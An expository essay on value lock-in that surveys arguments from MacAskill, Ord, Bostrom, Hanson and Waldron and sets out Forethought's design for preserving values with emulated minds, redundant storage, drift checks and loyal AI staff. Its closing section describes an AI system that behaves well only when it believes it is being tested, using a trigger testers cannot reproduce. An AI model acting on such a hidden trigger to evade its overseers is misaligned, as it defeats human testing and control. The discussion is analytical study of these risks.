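# Value lock-in: fixing a civilisation's values through preserved minds, lasting institutions and deference to authority

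## What value lock-in is and what a plan for it must settle

Value lock-in is the state in which a civilisation's values have more or less stopped changing and are very unlikely to start again. The philosopher William MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to the idea, comparing society to molten glass. Hot glass can take many shapes, but once it cools it keeps the shape it has, beautiful or deformed, unless it has shattered first. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) points out that this picture rests on contentious claims: that society is still plastic today, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to run from early plasticity to later rigidity. Lock-in might happen by accident, or somebody might plan it, in which case they would need a design.

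A society that wanted to ban slavery for ever would probably begin by writing the ban into its constitution, as Namibia did. Article 9 of the Namibian constitution, as published by the Constitute Project, forbids slavery, servitude and forced labour. Its definition of forced labour excludes work under a court's sentence, work required of detainees for hygiene, military and police duties, work in a public emergency, and ordinary communal obligations. Article 15 adds that if a farm's arrangements compel a worker's minor children to work for the employer, that is also forced labour. Article 5 makes the rights enforceable in the courts. Article 131, in the ICL Project's edition, is headed "Entrenchment of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms". Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change lawfully.

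The courts enforce the written ban and rule on borderline cases. It is hard for such an arrangement to preserve a ban "for ever". Emergency labour is lawful only where the emergency reasonably justifies it, and communal labour only where it is reasonable and normal, so the ban depends heavily on what judges find reasonable. Three centuries from now, judges might accept as a communal obligation something the drafters would have recognised as serfdom, without any change to the text. Or the judges might uphold the ban and the army might ignore them.

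The same legal tool can protect slavery. In February 1861, with the United States close to civil war, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio introduced a constitutional amendment under which no later amendment could give Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. The House passed it by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds it needed, according to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020). Too few states ratified it. The Thirteenth Amendment, adopted in 1865, instead abolished slavery "except as a punishment for crime", which settled one borderline case within the ban itself. I-CONnect's *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment*, a post on a constitutional law blog, treats the episode as a reason to temper enthusiasm for the amending power, since people can use it to entrench wrongs as well as rights. A reader who commented under the National Archives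 account noticed that Corwin's wording ruled out amendments against slavery but not an amendment repealing his own.

### Two definitions

In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) discusses lock-in as part of a theory of existential catastrophe. He argues that humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, which could mean extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. His definition concerns what people are able to do, since lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

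Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman quote that wording in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) but define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty instead. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any serious probability afterwards. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values, but afterwards their values all come from a much smaller set, and there is very little chance that anyone with power will later adopt values outside it. These probabilities are roughly those an observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, while still being unable to predict the weather or the exact DNA of future people.

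A definition of lock-in that uses the word "can" has to say who can make a change and what counts as an option for them. Suppose the society in the slavery case appoints guardians of the ban, and selects or builds them so that they will never want to lift it. The guardians have enough votes to repeal the ban at any time. Whether the ban is almost impossible to change depends on whether those votes make repeal an option, or whether the guardians' settled unwillingness counts as a kind of incapacity. Finnveden and colleagues find such questions hard to answer, particularly where somebody has created the guardians to dislike the change, so they ask only how likely the change is. MacAskill makes a similar point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A definition based on states that a society cannot escape would miss rulers who could change course but never do, and he regards those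 as some of the central cases.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that the probability definition fails to distinguish between two kinds of locked-in society. In one, a ruler might freeze his first guess about how society should look. Another might have argued about its values for a thousand years and still be willing to listen to new arguments, though nobody expects it to change its mind. The definition counts both as locked in. Ord's wording seems to handle this pair better, since the second society could still change if it found a reason to.

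The definition is also somewhat vague. MacAskill thinks it is the best available, but notes that it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He therefore sees no sharp line between lock-in and path-dependence, the ordinary way in which early events shape later ones. Writers also disagree about how long lock-in must last. Finnveden and colleagues count anything that lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to the value of the future. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*, means something that plausibly lasts for billions of years. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, uses a definition broad enough to include the Great Wall of China, but focuses on features of human culture that could do harm by persisting.

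The probability version is more useful for judging a plan. It depends on whether anyone powerful will hold different values in a million years, and the legal wording of a ban is only one factor in that. By that test, Namibia's entrenched article is nowhere near lock-in, because other states are free to disagree and a future Namibian government might break the constitution without amending it.

### The terms that the plans depend on

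A plan for lock-in has to guard against value drift, which is a change in the values of a person, an institution or an AI system that its earlier self would not have endorsed. The judges drift in this way when they come to accept serfdom. A change that narrowed the exception for convict labour, on grounds the drafters would have accepted, would not be drift.

Hopes of stopping drift altogether depend mostly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues assume roughly human ability and think superintelligence makes little difference to their argument. They focus on how AGI would change the staffing of institutions, which have always had to delegate to people with desires of their own. With AGI, the clerks, soldiers and judges could all be machines.

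That helps only if the AI systems pursue the right goals. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues treat it as unsolved, though they suspect that enough time and effort would solve it. Even a perfectly aligned system could serve bad goals, such as upholding slavery, if its designers intended them. Corrigibility is a separate property, an AI system's readiness to let people correct, retrain or stop it.

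A whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical computer copy of a particular person's brain that would think as that person does. Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that the technology would arrive soon after AGI. It interests people planning for lock-in because a copy could answer questions that the original person never considered. A plan's founders are the people whose values it aims to preserve. A preserved mind is an emulation, or some other AI system, stored unchanged so that later generations can consult it about what the founders valued.

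A permanent ban also needs an enforcer that nobody can overpower. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. This could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine with no rivals, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and whose followers enforced it on one another. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. He warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, with no other state to invade it, outcompete it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

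Finnveden and colleagues use a related concept, the dominant institution, which is a body with uncontested military and economic power over a civilisation. Such power does not amount to value lock-in, because a world republic might overturn its values at every election. Riedel includes the missing condition, stability, in a short definition that Formation Research reports: if an AGI singleton has stable values, those values are locked in.

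### The choices

A plan for value lock-in must specify what to fix. Finnveden and colleagues list several different kinds of thing that a very long-lived institution might uphold: democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, or whatever some particular group of humans would have wanted. Reverence for a religion is a particular value, and it could affect every part of life. The weapons ban is a prohibition, like the ban on slavery, and leaves people free to do anything else. Democracy is a procedure and might produce almost any result. Deferring to a group settles whose judgement counts but leaves open what that judgement will be.

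A plan must also settle who or what will hold the values. A text is easy to copy but records only a little of what its writers thought. A community passes its values on through upbringing and example. Preserved minds could hold far more detail than a text, and so could AI systems that had learned the values in training.

Whoever holds the values, cases will come up that the founders did not foresee. The interpreter is whoever decides what the fixed values require in such a case. An interpreter's decision has finality if nobody has authority to overturn it, whether or not it is correct. Planners can easily overlook finality because the power to make final decisions often belongs to someone other than the person who wrote the rules.

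The remaining choice is what may still change the values. A plan could let nothing change them, or it could make an institution stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

Four examples show how differently the choices can fall.

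| | What it fixes | Who holds it | Who interprets it | What may still change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unamendable constitutional clause | Usually a right or a prohibition | A text | Judges | New readings by the judges; a revolution or a new constitution |
| Religious order | A way of life under a founder's rule | A text and a community | The order's superiors and assemblies | Those same bodies; a higher religious authority; the habits of new members |
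| Council of emulated founders | Whatever the founders would judge right | Preserved minds | The same minds | The founders' own second thoughts, unless the operators always restart the stored originals |
| AI trained on a written charter | The charter's mixture of values, prohibitions and procedures | A text and the trained system | The AI system, unless humans keep the last word | A new charter or retraining, if the system is corrigible |

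Any citizen can compare a judge's ruling with the text of the constitutional clause and object if the two do not match. The emulated council offers no such check, since the minds that hold the values also interpret them, and an outsider who thinks the council has misunderstood the founders has little evidence to cite. The charter-trained AI's values exist both in the document and in whatever the system learned from it, and the two may differ without anyone noticing. MacAskill imagines operators reloading the original AI to check its successors, which would make that plan resemble the council.

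A plan can also be strict in one respect and lax in another. The society that wants to end slavery might write a ban that nobody may lawfully amend, then let a new government replace all the judges every four years. Because new judges could decline to enforce the ban, it would last only as long as voters wanted it to.

Three positions on lock-in follow from these choices. The first is to fix the values themselves, by deciding what they are, giving them to the most faithful holder available, and allowing little or no change afterwards. The second is to leave values open, so that later generations may revise any of them, including the ban on slavery. The third is to fix only the procedure for changing values and accept whatever values result. An example is the long reflection, a proposed period in which a secure civilisation deliberates about its values before it does anything irreversible.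 People who want only a few prohibitions to be permanent do not fit neatly into any of these positions, because they fix some values but may agree with the advocates of openness about nearly everything else.

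## The case for fixing values permanently

Most people who argue for fixing values want to prevent something they expect to go wrong otherwise. Competition might wipe out everything people enjoy. Cultures might drift towards collapse, or a society might do something terrible in a bad year and regret it. A single disaster, such as a war, could end civilisation. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without the others. The arguments also differ a lot in how much of a society's values they would fix, and most of the writers who make them want to fix less than one might guess.

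### Competition could remove what people value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep moving in good directions because it has so far. He thinks past progress is weak evidence for this. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers would still find themselves on a planet where it flourished, with a history of progress behind them. And even if past progress was no accident, the conditions that produced it could end.

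Bostrom's central case involves uploads, his word for whole-brain emulations. An upload can copy itself almost instantly and the copy needs no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days. Unrestricted copying is exponential, but even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of the time elapsed. Average income would therefore fall until uploads could barely afford to make another copy. Rich countries have escaped this so far because people there want few children and raise them slowly, but Bostrom regards that as a temporary mismatch between desires that evolved long ago and present conditions. Uploads who wanted as many copies as possible would soon outnumber the rest.

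Once income is close to subsistence, how people spend it matters a great deal. Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they are conscious and still do some things for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, philosophy or bringing up children. Whatever they spend on these activities is unavailable for work and copying, so competitors who give them up get ahead. Competitors also gain by handing their arithmetic, then their writing, then their decision-making to specialist modules, until there may be no conscious mind left. The result could be a wealthy and very complex society with nobody to benefit from it, or one full of conscious workers who do nothing but drudgery. Bostrom would count it as a disaster even if eudaemonic agents survived with a dwindling share of the world's wealth, because their rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

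Bostrom doubts that music and humour would survive as displays of fitness, though seemingly useless traits such as the peacock's tail often do. Uploads may well not reproduce sexually, and an auditor could verify somebody's abilities more easily than a display could prove them. He also points out that many displays that take a lot of resources have no value in themselves.

One response is to stop the ruthless competitors from ever arising. Uploads could prevent copying errors by checking each copy against the original, but people also change by learning, growing up and enhancing themselves. To rule that out, a society would have to ban experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom rejects such a "fossilized" world as undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, since some people alive today would willingly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. He prefers to change the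 incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that those who spent some of their time on things like dancing could still prosper. But a country that did this alone would fall behind the others, and selection would start again between countries. He concludes that only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could keep the policy going.

All this depends on how much the valued activities slow growth. Suppose ruthless agents multiply at a rate *r* and eudaemonic agents at a slightly lower rate, *r* − *c*, where *c* is the growth they give up for the things they enjoy. After *t* years, the ratio of eudaemonic to ruthless agents is e^(−*ct*) times its starting value. If *c* is 1% a year, the ratio halves about every 69 years and falls by a factor of about 22,000 in a thousand years. A small gap in growth rates is therefore enough, but it has to persist. A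 large one-time loss would reduce the eudaemonic agents' share once and have no further effect. Bostrom assumes a persistent gap without trying to show that there will be one. He says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution will take this course by default, and his conclusion is conditional on it.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest the gap could be close to zero, because an aligned AI system might be equally good at earning money, defending territory and settling new planets whatever its final goal. Somebody who loves music could then own AI systems that compete as well as anyone else's, and spend the proceeds on concerts later. Only the concerts that can't wait would put her at a disadvantage. They add that if one coalition already dominates and has as many aligned agents as it wants, a rival is unlikely to overtake it just because the rival's values suit some new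 technology better.

I think this is the best objection to Bostrom's argument, but he anticipated a version of it.

In that version, eudaemonic agents spend their own money on what they value and the market supplies it. Bostrom replies that more productive rivals might rob them or get governments to pass laws in the rivals' favour, and would in any case reach the unclaimed resources of space first. People who would all like eudaemonic life to continue might each leave the expense to others. The eudaemonic agents' own values might also change over the ages, with nothing to reverse the change. This last reply matters most for lock-in. The music lover who postpones her concerts for a million years has to go on loving music, so competition is harmless in her case only if something has already made her values stable.

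Even so, Bostrom proposes fixing less than a whole morality. His singleton would have to keep only a constitution that protects eudaemonic life, and the taxes and bans needed to uphold it, for ever. It could be a minimal structure that barely disturbs people's lives, and it could allow novelty because it would keep the power to intervene later.

### Cultures could drift without correction

While Bostrom fears selection that works too well, the economist Robin Hanson fears that selection among cultures has almost stopped working. In *Our Big Oops* (2025) he compares humanity to a driver, who stays on the road only if the car's speed, the bends and the delays in steering stay within certain limits. Cultural evolution can likewise keep up with changes in the environment, and with random changes inside each culture, only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection between them.

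On Hanson's account, conditions three hundred years ago helped keep cultures suited to survival. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, all reluctant to change, and its population doubled roughly once in a thousand years. War, famine and disease destroyed cultures that had picked up bad habits, and their neighbours took over the land. Since then, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

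Hanson thinks innovation still works where firms and individuals can try out new technologies and business practices separately and copy whatever succeeds. He worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as when to marry or how much schooling to expect. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outside summary of a talk he gave in 2024, traces the idea to biology, where he holds that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. Low fertility is his clearest example of a norm gone wrong. If it continues, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups that double every twenty years, such as the Amish, would become most of the world's population within a few centuries, and might then grow rich and start drifting themselves.

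The evidence for the general mechanism is weaker than the story suggests. Hanson often uses companies as a model. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* he writes that firms last less than twenty years on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mostly because their cultures go bad, and that two-thirds of corporate efforts to change culture fail. A reader replied that firms may enter the index partly through luck and fall out when the luck ends, which would produce the same turnover without cultural decay.

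A more basic objection is that people may not care whether their values are adaptive. A society that abolished slavery did not need to check first whether abolition would help it multiply. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. That is a good reason to care about survival, but not to adopt whichever values spread fastest, because descendants who survived by dropping everything their ancestors cared about would achieve little for those ancestors.

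It is also unclear why drift would justify fixing values now. If Hanson is right, present values already reflect a century or more of drift, and freezing them would preserve the damage. Fixed values also wouldn't adjust to changing conditions. His *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists eight ways to repair cultural evolution, two of which come close to fixing values. People could treat the existing culture as sacred and activists as villains, or they could return wholesale to the norms of successful cultures from before 1700. Respondents to his polls liked both ideas but thought them extremely hard to carry out. They gave the best overall scores to letting capitalism run everything, including marriage and law, and to splitting the world into dozens of insular cultures.

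The same post lists 32 modern trends, which Hanson asked people to rate for how maladaptive they were. The first is the abolition of slavery and serfdom. He doesn't claim that abolition was a mistake, but anyone who returned to all the norms of 1700 would have to decide whether to keep it. In *Nature, Culture, Or Law?* (2024) he adds that any such return would have to allow for changing technology and circumstances, so even this remedy couldn't keep values entirely fixed.

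Hanson's favourite remedy is futarchy, a form of government in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He would give perhaps 30% of the weight to a sacred long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not reach, such as the date when a million people live in space. The rest would go to ordinary aims such as peace, income and leisure. This would fix one goal for a long time but leave most values alone, and people would presumably have to choose a new goal after reaching the first. In the autumn of 2026, Hanson was still looking for ways to steer culture. He warned in *Directed Culture Trials*, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless people find some way to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation. He does not seek to fix values permanently, and his argument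 supports lock-in mainly by undermining the hope that open-ended change will turn out well without guidance.

### A society could bind itself in advance

The social theorist Jon Elster made the story of Ulysses a standard model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He knows he'll want to go to them once he hears it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, stop their own ears with wax and refuse any later order to untie him. His earlier judgement should take priority because he can predict how the song will distort his later one. A constitution might do the same for a society. In a calm period, people rule out some options, or make them slow and difficult, so that they won't take them in a panic.

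Bostrom describes a private version called a safety pact. Before altering your mind, you give agents you trust the power to undo the alteration if they think it has changed you in ways you wouldn't have approved of beforehand. An upload could give this power to a copy of itself. The pact protects against value drift in almost exactly the sense used here, and it restrains the same person who set it up.

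Advanced AI might make it easier for a society to foresee a period when its judgement will be unreliable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can do research could drive a century of technological progress in a decade, while people would still think at their usual speed. It gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the pace. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would have chosen a much riskier course. A society that expects to have to decide that quickly, or expects AI systems to reshape its values, has a reason to settle some matters beforehand.

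But Ulysses asked to be tied up only until the ship had passed the island. If the danger is a panic lasting months, a waiting period or requiring two separate votes would deal with it. Advocates of a permanent rule have to show that the temptation will never go away, or that giving in to it even once would be irreversible.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised the deeper problem that a society divided over rights is not in Ulysses' position. Some citizens think that a right to free speech covers racist abuse and others think that it doesn't, and both sides may be clear-headed, well informed and sincere. If today's majority entrenches its answer and tomorrow's majority disagrees, there's no reason to assume that the first majority was thinking more clearly. Waldron imagines a woman who decides, after long doubt, that she believes in God. She locks up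 her theology books and gives a friend the keys, telling him never to return them. Later she has new doubts and asks for the keys. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side in an argument she is still having with herself, rather than protecting her reason from a passing weakness. Waldron also points out that ropes restrain Ulysses mechanically, whereas judges applying a constitution must use their own judgement on the questions in dispute.

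In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster conceded that the makers of constitutions are often trying to bind other people. This applies even more strongly to a rule meant to last a million years, since nearly everyone it restrains will have had no part in making it.

A supporter of a slavery ban can drop the Ulysses model and reply that the ban protects people whom the majority might enslave, rather than protecting the majority from itself. Those people would be the first to lose their votes. When Waldron later set out his case in *The Core of the Case against Judicial Review* (2006), he assumed a society with working democratic institutions and a general commitment to rights. Someone planning for the very long term can't assume that these conditions will hold, which is a decent argument for entrenching the conditions themselves, such as the vote and freedom from slavery. It is a much weaker argument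 for entrenching the disputed details of rights, where Waldron's objection still mostly applies.

### Some guarantees may need permanence

Finnveden and colleagues focus mostly on whether lock-in is feasible and only briefly discuss whether it would be good. They mention basic human rights as something that might be worth securing for a very long time. Another candidate is a ban on weapons powerful enough to bring down civilisation, because many groups with different values would agree that nobody should use such weapons even once. They also suggest that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in something worse.

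This last suggestion rests on arithmetic. If a society with no fixed values has a one in a thousand chance each year of falling under a regime nobody can remove, its chance of staying open for *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*. That is about 37% after a thousand years and less than one in twenty thousand after ten thousand. These figures are illustrative, but any constant yearly risk eventually gives the same result. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that over long enough periods we should expect a society to end up in some stable state. A society that stays open for millions of years must have made the closed states extremely unlikely, which they already regard as a minimal kind of stabilisation. So someone who wants a society to stay open that long may need to make at least one thing permanent.

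They also have a more speculative idea about rivals. Suppose two equally strong countries could divide some territory evenly, but one expects to be much stronger in ten years. It promises to keep to the even split. The other country has no reason to believe this, because its rival will be able to demand more once it is stronger, so it might prefer to fight now while the odds are equal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both countries would be better off if the promise were binding, but there is nobody above them to enforce it.

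AI systems could perhaps make a compromise between rivals binding. The rivals would together design AI systems whose goal was to uphold the compromise, and give them enough military power to enforce it against either side. The agreement would then no longer depend on what the stronger country wanted ten years later. Finnveden and colleagues think that disagreement between rivals is a bigger obstacle to lock-in than its economic cost, so such an arrangement could make lock-in more likely as well as more attractive.

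Each country would have to be sure that the other had not built a hidden loyalty into the army, and an army that neither country can overrule is dangerous if its designers made a mistake. The bargain would also reflect how strong the parties were when they signed it, and people who had no say in it might live under it for ever. Two slaveholding powers could use the same kind of bargain to guarantee each other's slavery, as Corwin's amendment was meant to do for the American states.

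Part of this objection can be answered, because enforcers can solve the commitment problem just by preventing either side from changing the terms alone. They could still accept changes approved by both sides or by a wider vote. Finnveden and colleagues note that people could also tighten the arrangement gradually, starting with a system that should last a few decades and extending it as they learned more about AI and what they wanted. People outside the bargain would still have no say unless the parties chose to give them one.

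A remaining worry is that an enforcer strong enough to guarantee a short list could later guarantee a long one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that protecting a few endorsed procedures might take some of the same methods as locking in particular values. A partial reply is that any civilisation must control weapons of mass destruction to survive, so much of the enforcement would be needed even without lock-in. But this only shows that the danger is hard to avoid, because whoever captured the weapons inspectorate would still have most of what they needed to impose everything else.

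### A whole moral code or a short list

None of these arguments justifies fixing every value. If the danger is competition, a society must protect beings with conscious, enjoyable lives from being outbred, but it can leave open how they live. If the danger is drift, it needs some goal or feedback that rules out collapse, but a complete moral code from any particular year might itself be maladaptive. Precommitment works best for the conditions of fair politics and worst for contested rights. The remaining cases involve disasters that allow no second attempt and agreements that would break down if one party could leave.

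The case for fixing everything has to rest on confidence in one's own values. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any group with a preference about the future has some reason to prevent large departures from it. For most people this reason is limited, because once everyone is rich and safe, they have less and less to gain from controlling distant galaxies. But a person who thinks that twice as much of some good thing is always twice as good, and who cares about the far future as much as the present, will mainly want the resources of space to go to the right use, and will regard almost any later change of values as an enormous loss. This reasoning is consistent, but it works equally well for a person whose values are terrible. Anyone who doubts their own values even a little has to weigh that loss against the chance that later generations would be correcting a mistake.

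## How preserved minds and loyal AI systems could hold values fixed

The most detailed design so far for keeping a set of values fixed is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They argue that people who had AGI could build an institution that preserved almost any values for millions of years. They don't argue that anyone should, and they worked out the details partly because unscrupulous people might try it.

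Finnveden and colleagues start with what has brought governments down in the past. Foreign armies invade, as they did when they ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors want different things. New technology favours new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Soldiers and officials turn against the regime. Removing only one of these causes might achieve little. They mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing. Their design removes all the causes together by combining a world government with machines that don't age or rebel.

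To keep a ban on slavery for a million years, such a government would have to store a record of what the ban means, apply it to cases nobody foresaw, make sure its staff carry out the decisions, and stop anyone from overthrowing the government.

### Storing a mind instead of a text

The people who wrote the Bible influenced the world for thousands of years through their writing, but, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, nobody can now work out what they would have thought about dilemmas new technology has created. The drafters of a slavery ban would run into the same problem. Suppose a firm starts a thousand copies of an emulated accountant every morning and deletes them every evening. The accountant agreed to this before the first copying, and the copies say they don't mind. Careful readers of Namibia's Article 9 could argue either way about whether this is slavery, but an emulation of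 one of its drafters could listen to the facts and answer.

If brain emulation does not exist yet when the founders want to build the institution, they could use a newly designed AI system as the preserved mind. It would spend a long time learning what they meant by slavery, go through many borderline cases with them, and keep a large amount of data about them to predict their opinions. Finnveden and colleagues think this would also give the founders more control over the goals. Emulated people also have private wishes, and ten copies of one person could come into conflict because each would care about their own happiness.

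Either kind of mind is a long string of bits, and the simplest way to protect a bit is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, the majority of three copies is wrong only when at least two fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the probability falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of about 30. More efficient error-correcting codes exist. The same method also protects computation if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result.

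Real hardware is far more reliable than this, but errors would still accumulate over a billion years. In a forum discussion of the Forethought paper, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for that long. Finnveden used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors per hundred billion bits per day, and assumed that the computer would reset each bit to the majority value among its copies once a day. A bit with no backup has about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies, any given bit is almost certain to survive, but something like a million of the petabyte's bits would still go wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without error.

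Finnveden then allowed for accidents that destroy a whole machine. He imagined five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and staff who replace a lost copy within a day. The chance that at least one site is working at every moment for a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that devoted 96% of its storage to backups would lose out to its rivals. Finnveden agreed that backing up every bit this way would be a serious handicap, but thought that backing up a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would take little storage.

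These calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that a single event corrupts every copy in the same way. Five copies then fail about 0.101% of the time instead of 0.001%, and adding more copies would hardly help. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting the computer. Keeping copies at distant sites is meant to protect against those events. Staff also tend to notice large accidents, so they can usually repair one site before another is damaged. A faulty update that every site accepted at once would be a much bigger threat than an earthquake.

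The scheme also requires somebody to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware, because majority voting can't repair a disk that has lost its magnetism. The preserved mind therefore lasts only as long as the civilisation around it keeps working.

### Judging a hard case

When the accountant's case comes up, the government starts the drafter's stored mind afresh to judge it. It does this for each hard case, with no memory of any earlier one, to avoid the gradual drift from ruling to ruling that might affect a judge who had sat for three hundred years. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compares a similar arrangement to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, and treating their views as decisive.

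A fresh judge still has to learn the facts. If the drafter died before anyone had emulated a brain, somebody must explain what an emulation is, and the explanation could affect the ruling. The judge might also rule differently if the briefing opened with the accountant's consent rather than the nightly deletions. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting many copies of the judge and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies, and then discuss the case together. This would make the result less arbitrary, though probably still somewhat arbitrary.

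Learning about a case might also change the judge's values. This is often hard to distinguish from a sensible response to new information. Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs that a judge's values have drifted, and a way to check for each.

One sign is that the briefed judge flatly contradicts the original. If the original judge said plainly that nobody may own a person, and the briefed judge approves a slave market, any sensible listener would notice. The institution can catch such contradictions by having copies of the judge that know less about the case supervise the copies that know more.

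Another sign is that an honest summary of the briefed judge's conclusion would appal the original. A long argument may have led the briefed judge to a strange conclusion without any single step looking wrong. So the institution gives a less-informed copy a short, accurate account of the reasoning and asks whether it breaks a rule that the copy never wanted broken. Some AI systems could search for the accurate summary most likely to provoke a rejection. Less-informed copies could also question the briefed judge at length, or examine parts of its reasoning directly.

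The remaining sign is that rulings depend on something the judges themselves think shouldn't matter, such as which argument they heard first. The institution can check for this with the varied briefing already described. If the copies that heard about the deletions first all rule one way and the rest all rule the other way, the order of the briefing decided the case.

These tests work best where the founders had firm rules. They are much less informative about questions the founders never considered, because a less-informed copy may have no settled view for the briefed judge to violate. They also show only whether the founders would object to a ruling, not whether a fresh judge decides well.

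Sometimes the checks will fail to settle a case. The supervisors may reject every briefed judge, or the copies may keep disagreeing however long they talk. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could then stop its judges from thinking further about the case. It would choose an option that was probably not the best but definitely not catastrophic, such as forbidding the firm to copy anyone. If a particular argument caused the trouble, the institution could build simple AI systems to recognise that argument and keep it from the judges in future.

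### Getting the decisions carried out

Most of the institution's staff would be AI systems that inspect workplaces, run power stations and command soldiers, and never decide hard cases. The institution could keep them loyal by giving each system its own copy of the values and checking from time to time that the copy hasn't changed. But Finnveden and colleagues suspect that an institution with a complicated goal would prefer to interpret it centrally and have every other system try to do what the interpreters want.

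Under central interpretation, an inspector that finds the thousand accountants needs a fairly accurate idea of what the interpreters would say and a desire to follow them, but it doesn't need a theory of slavery. Supervisors can test the two requirements separately. They can compare the inspector's predictions with the interpreters' real answers, and they can check whether it wants to follow the interpreters, which is simpler than checking whether it agrees with a whole set of values. If the inspector doesn't know what the interpreters would say, it will also want to ask them, whereas a system that merely shared most of the founders' values might act on its own view.

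The institution could also spend far more effort on each question if it had to answer it only once. When the right answer is unclear, a central ruling helps everyone coordinate. If each region had its own version of the ban, inspectors in one region might free copies that inspectors in the next would send back to work. Finnveden and colleagues worry that such differences could grow into conflicts that did more damage than a wrong ruling.

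The main drawback is that everything depends on the centre. The institution could reduce this risk by keeping several interpreters and making them settle disagreements before issuing a ruling. Distance is also a limit because a branch in another solar system might wait years for a reply. Branches that far apart would need their own stored interpreters and a predetermined procedure for resolving any differences when they met.

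AI systems that learn on the job may also drift from their original values. For most tasks, the institution can frequently reset a system to a state it has already tested thoroughly. It could reset an AI workplace inspector every morning, for example. An AI researcher that needs months to understand a problem can't be reset daily, so less-informed copies would supervise its work and approve each new insight or design. The copies might not be able to judge every step, but they could block anything dangerous. The institution could also give several similar systems the same job, which would make it easy to notice if one had drifted at random.

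A disloyal system might behave well only when it thought it was being tested. Testers at least as capable as the system should know which clues would reveal a test and can avoid leaving them, but they cannot fake every situation. For example, the two prime factors of some very large numbers are extremely hard to find but easy to check by multiplying. A system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the factors of one such number, and then act against the institution. The testers couldn't discover this by experiment, because they would have no factors to show it.

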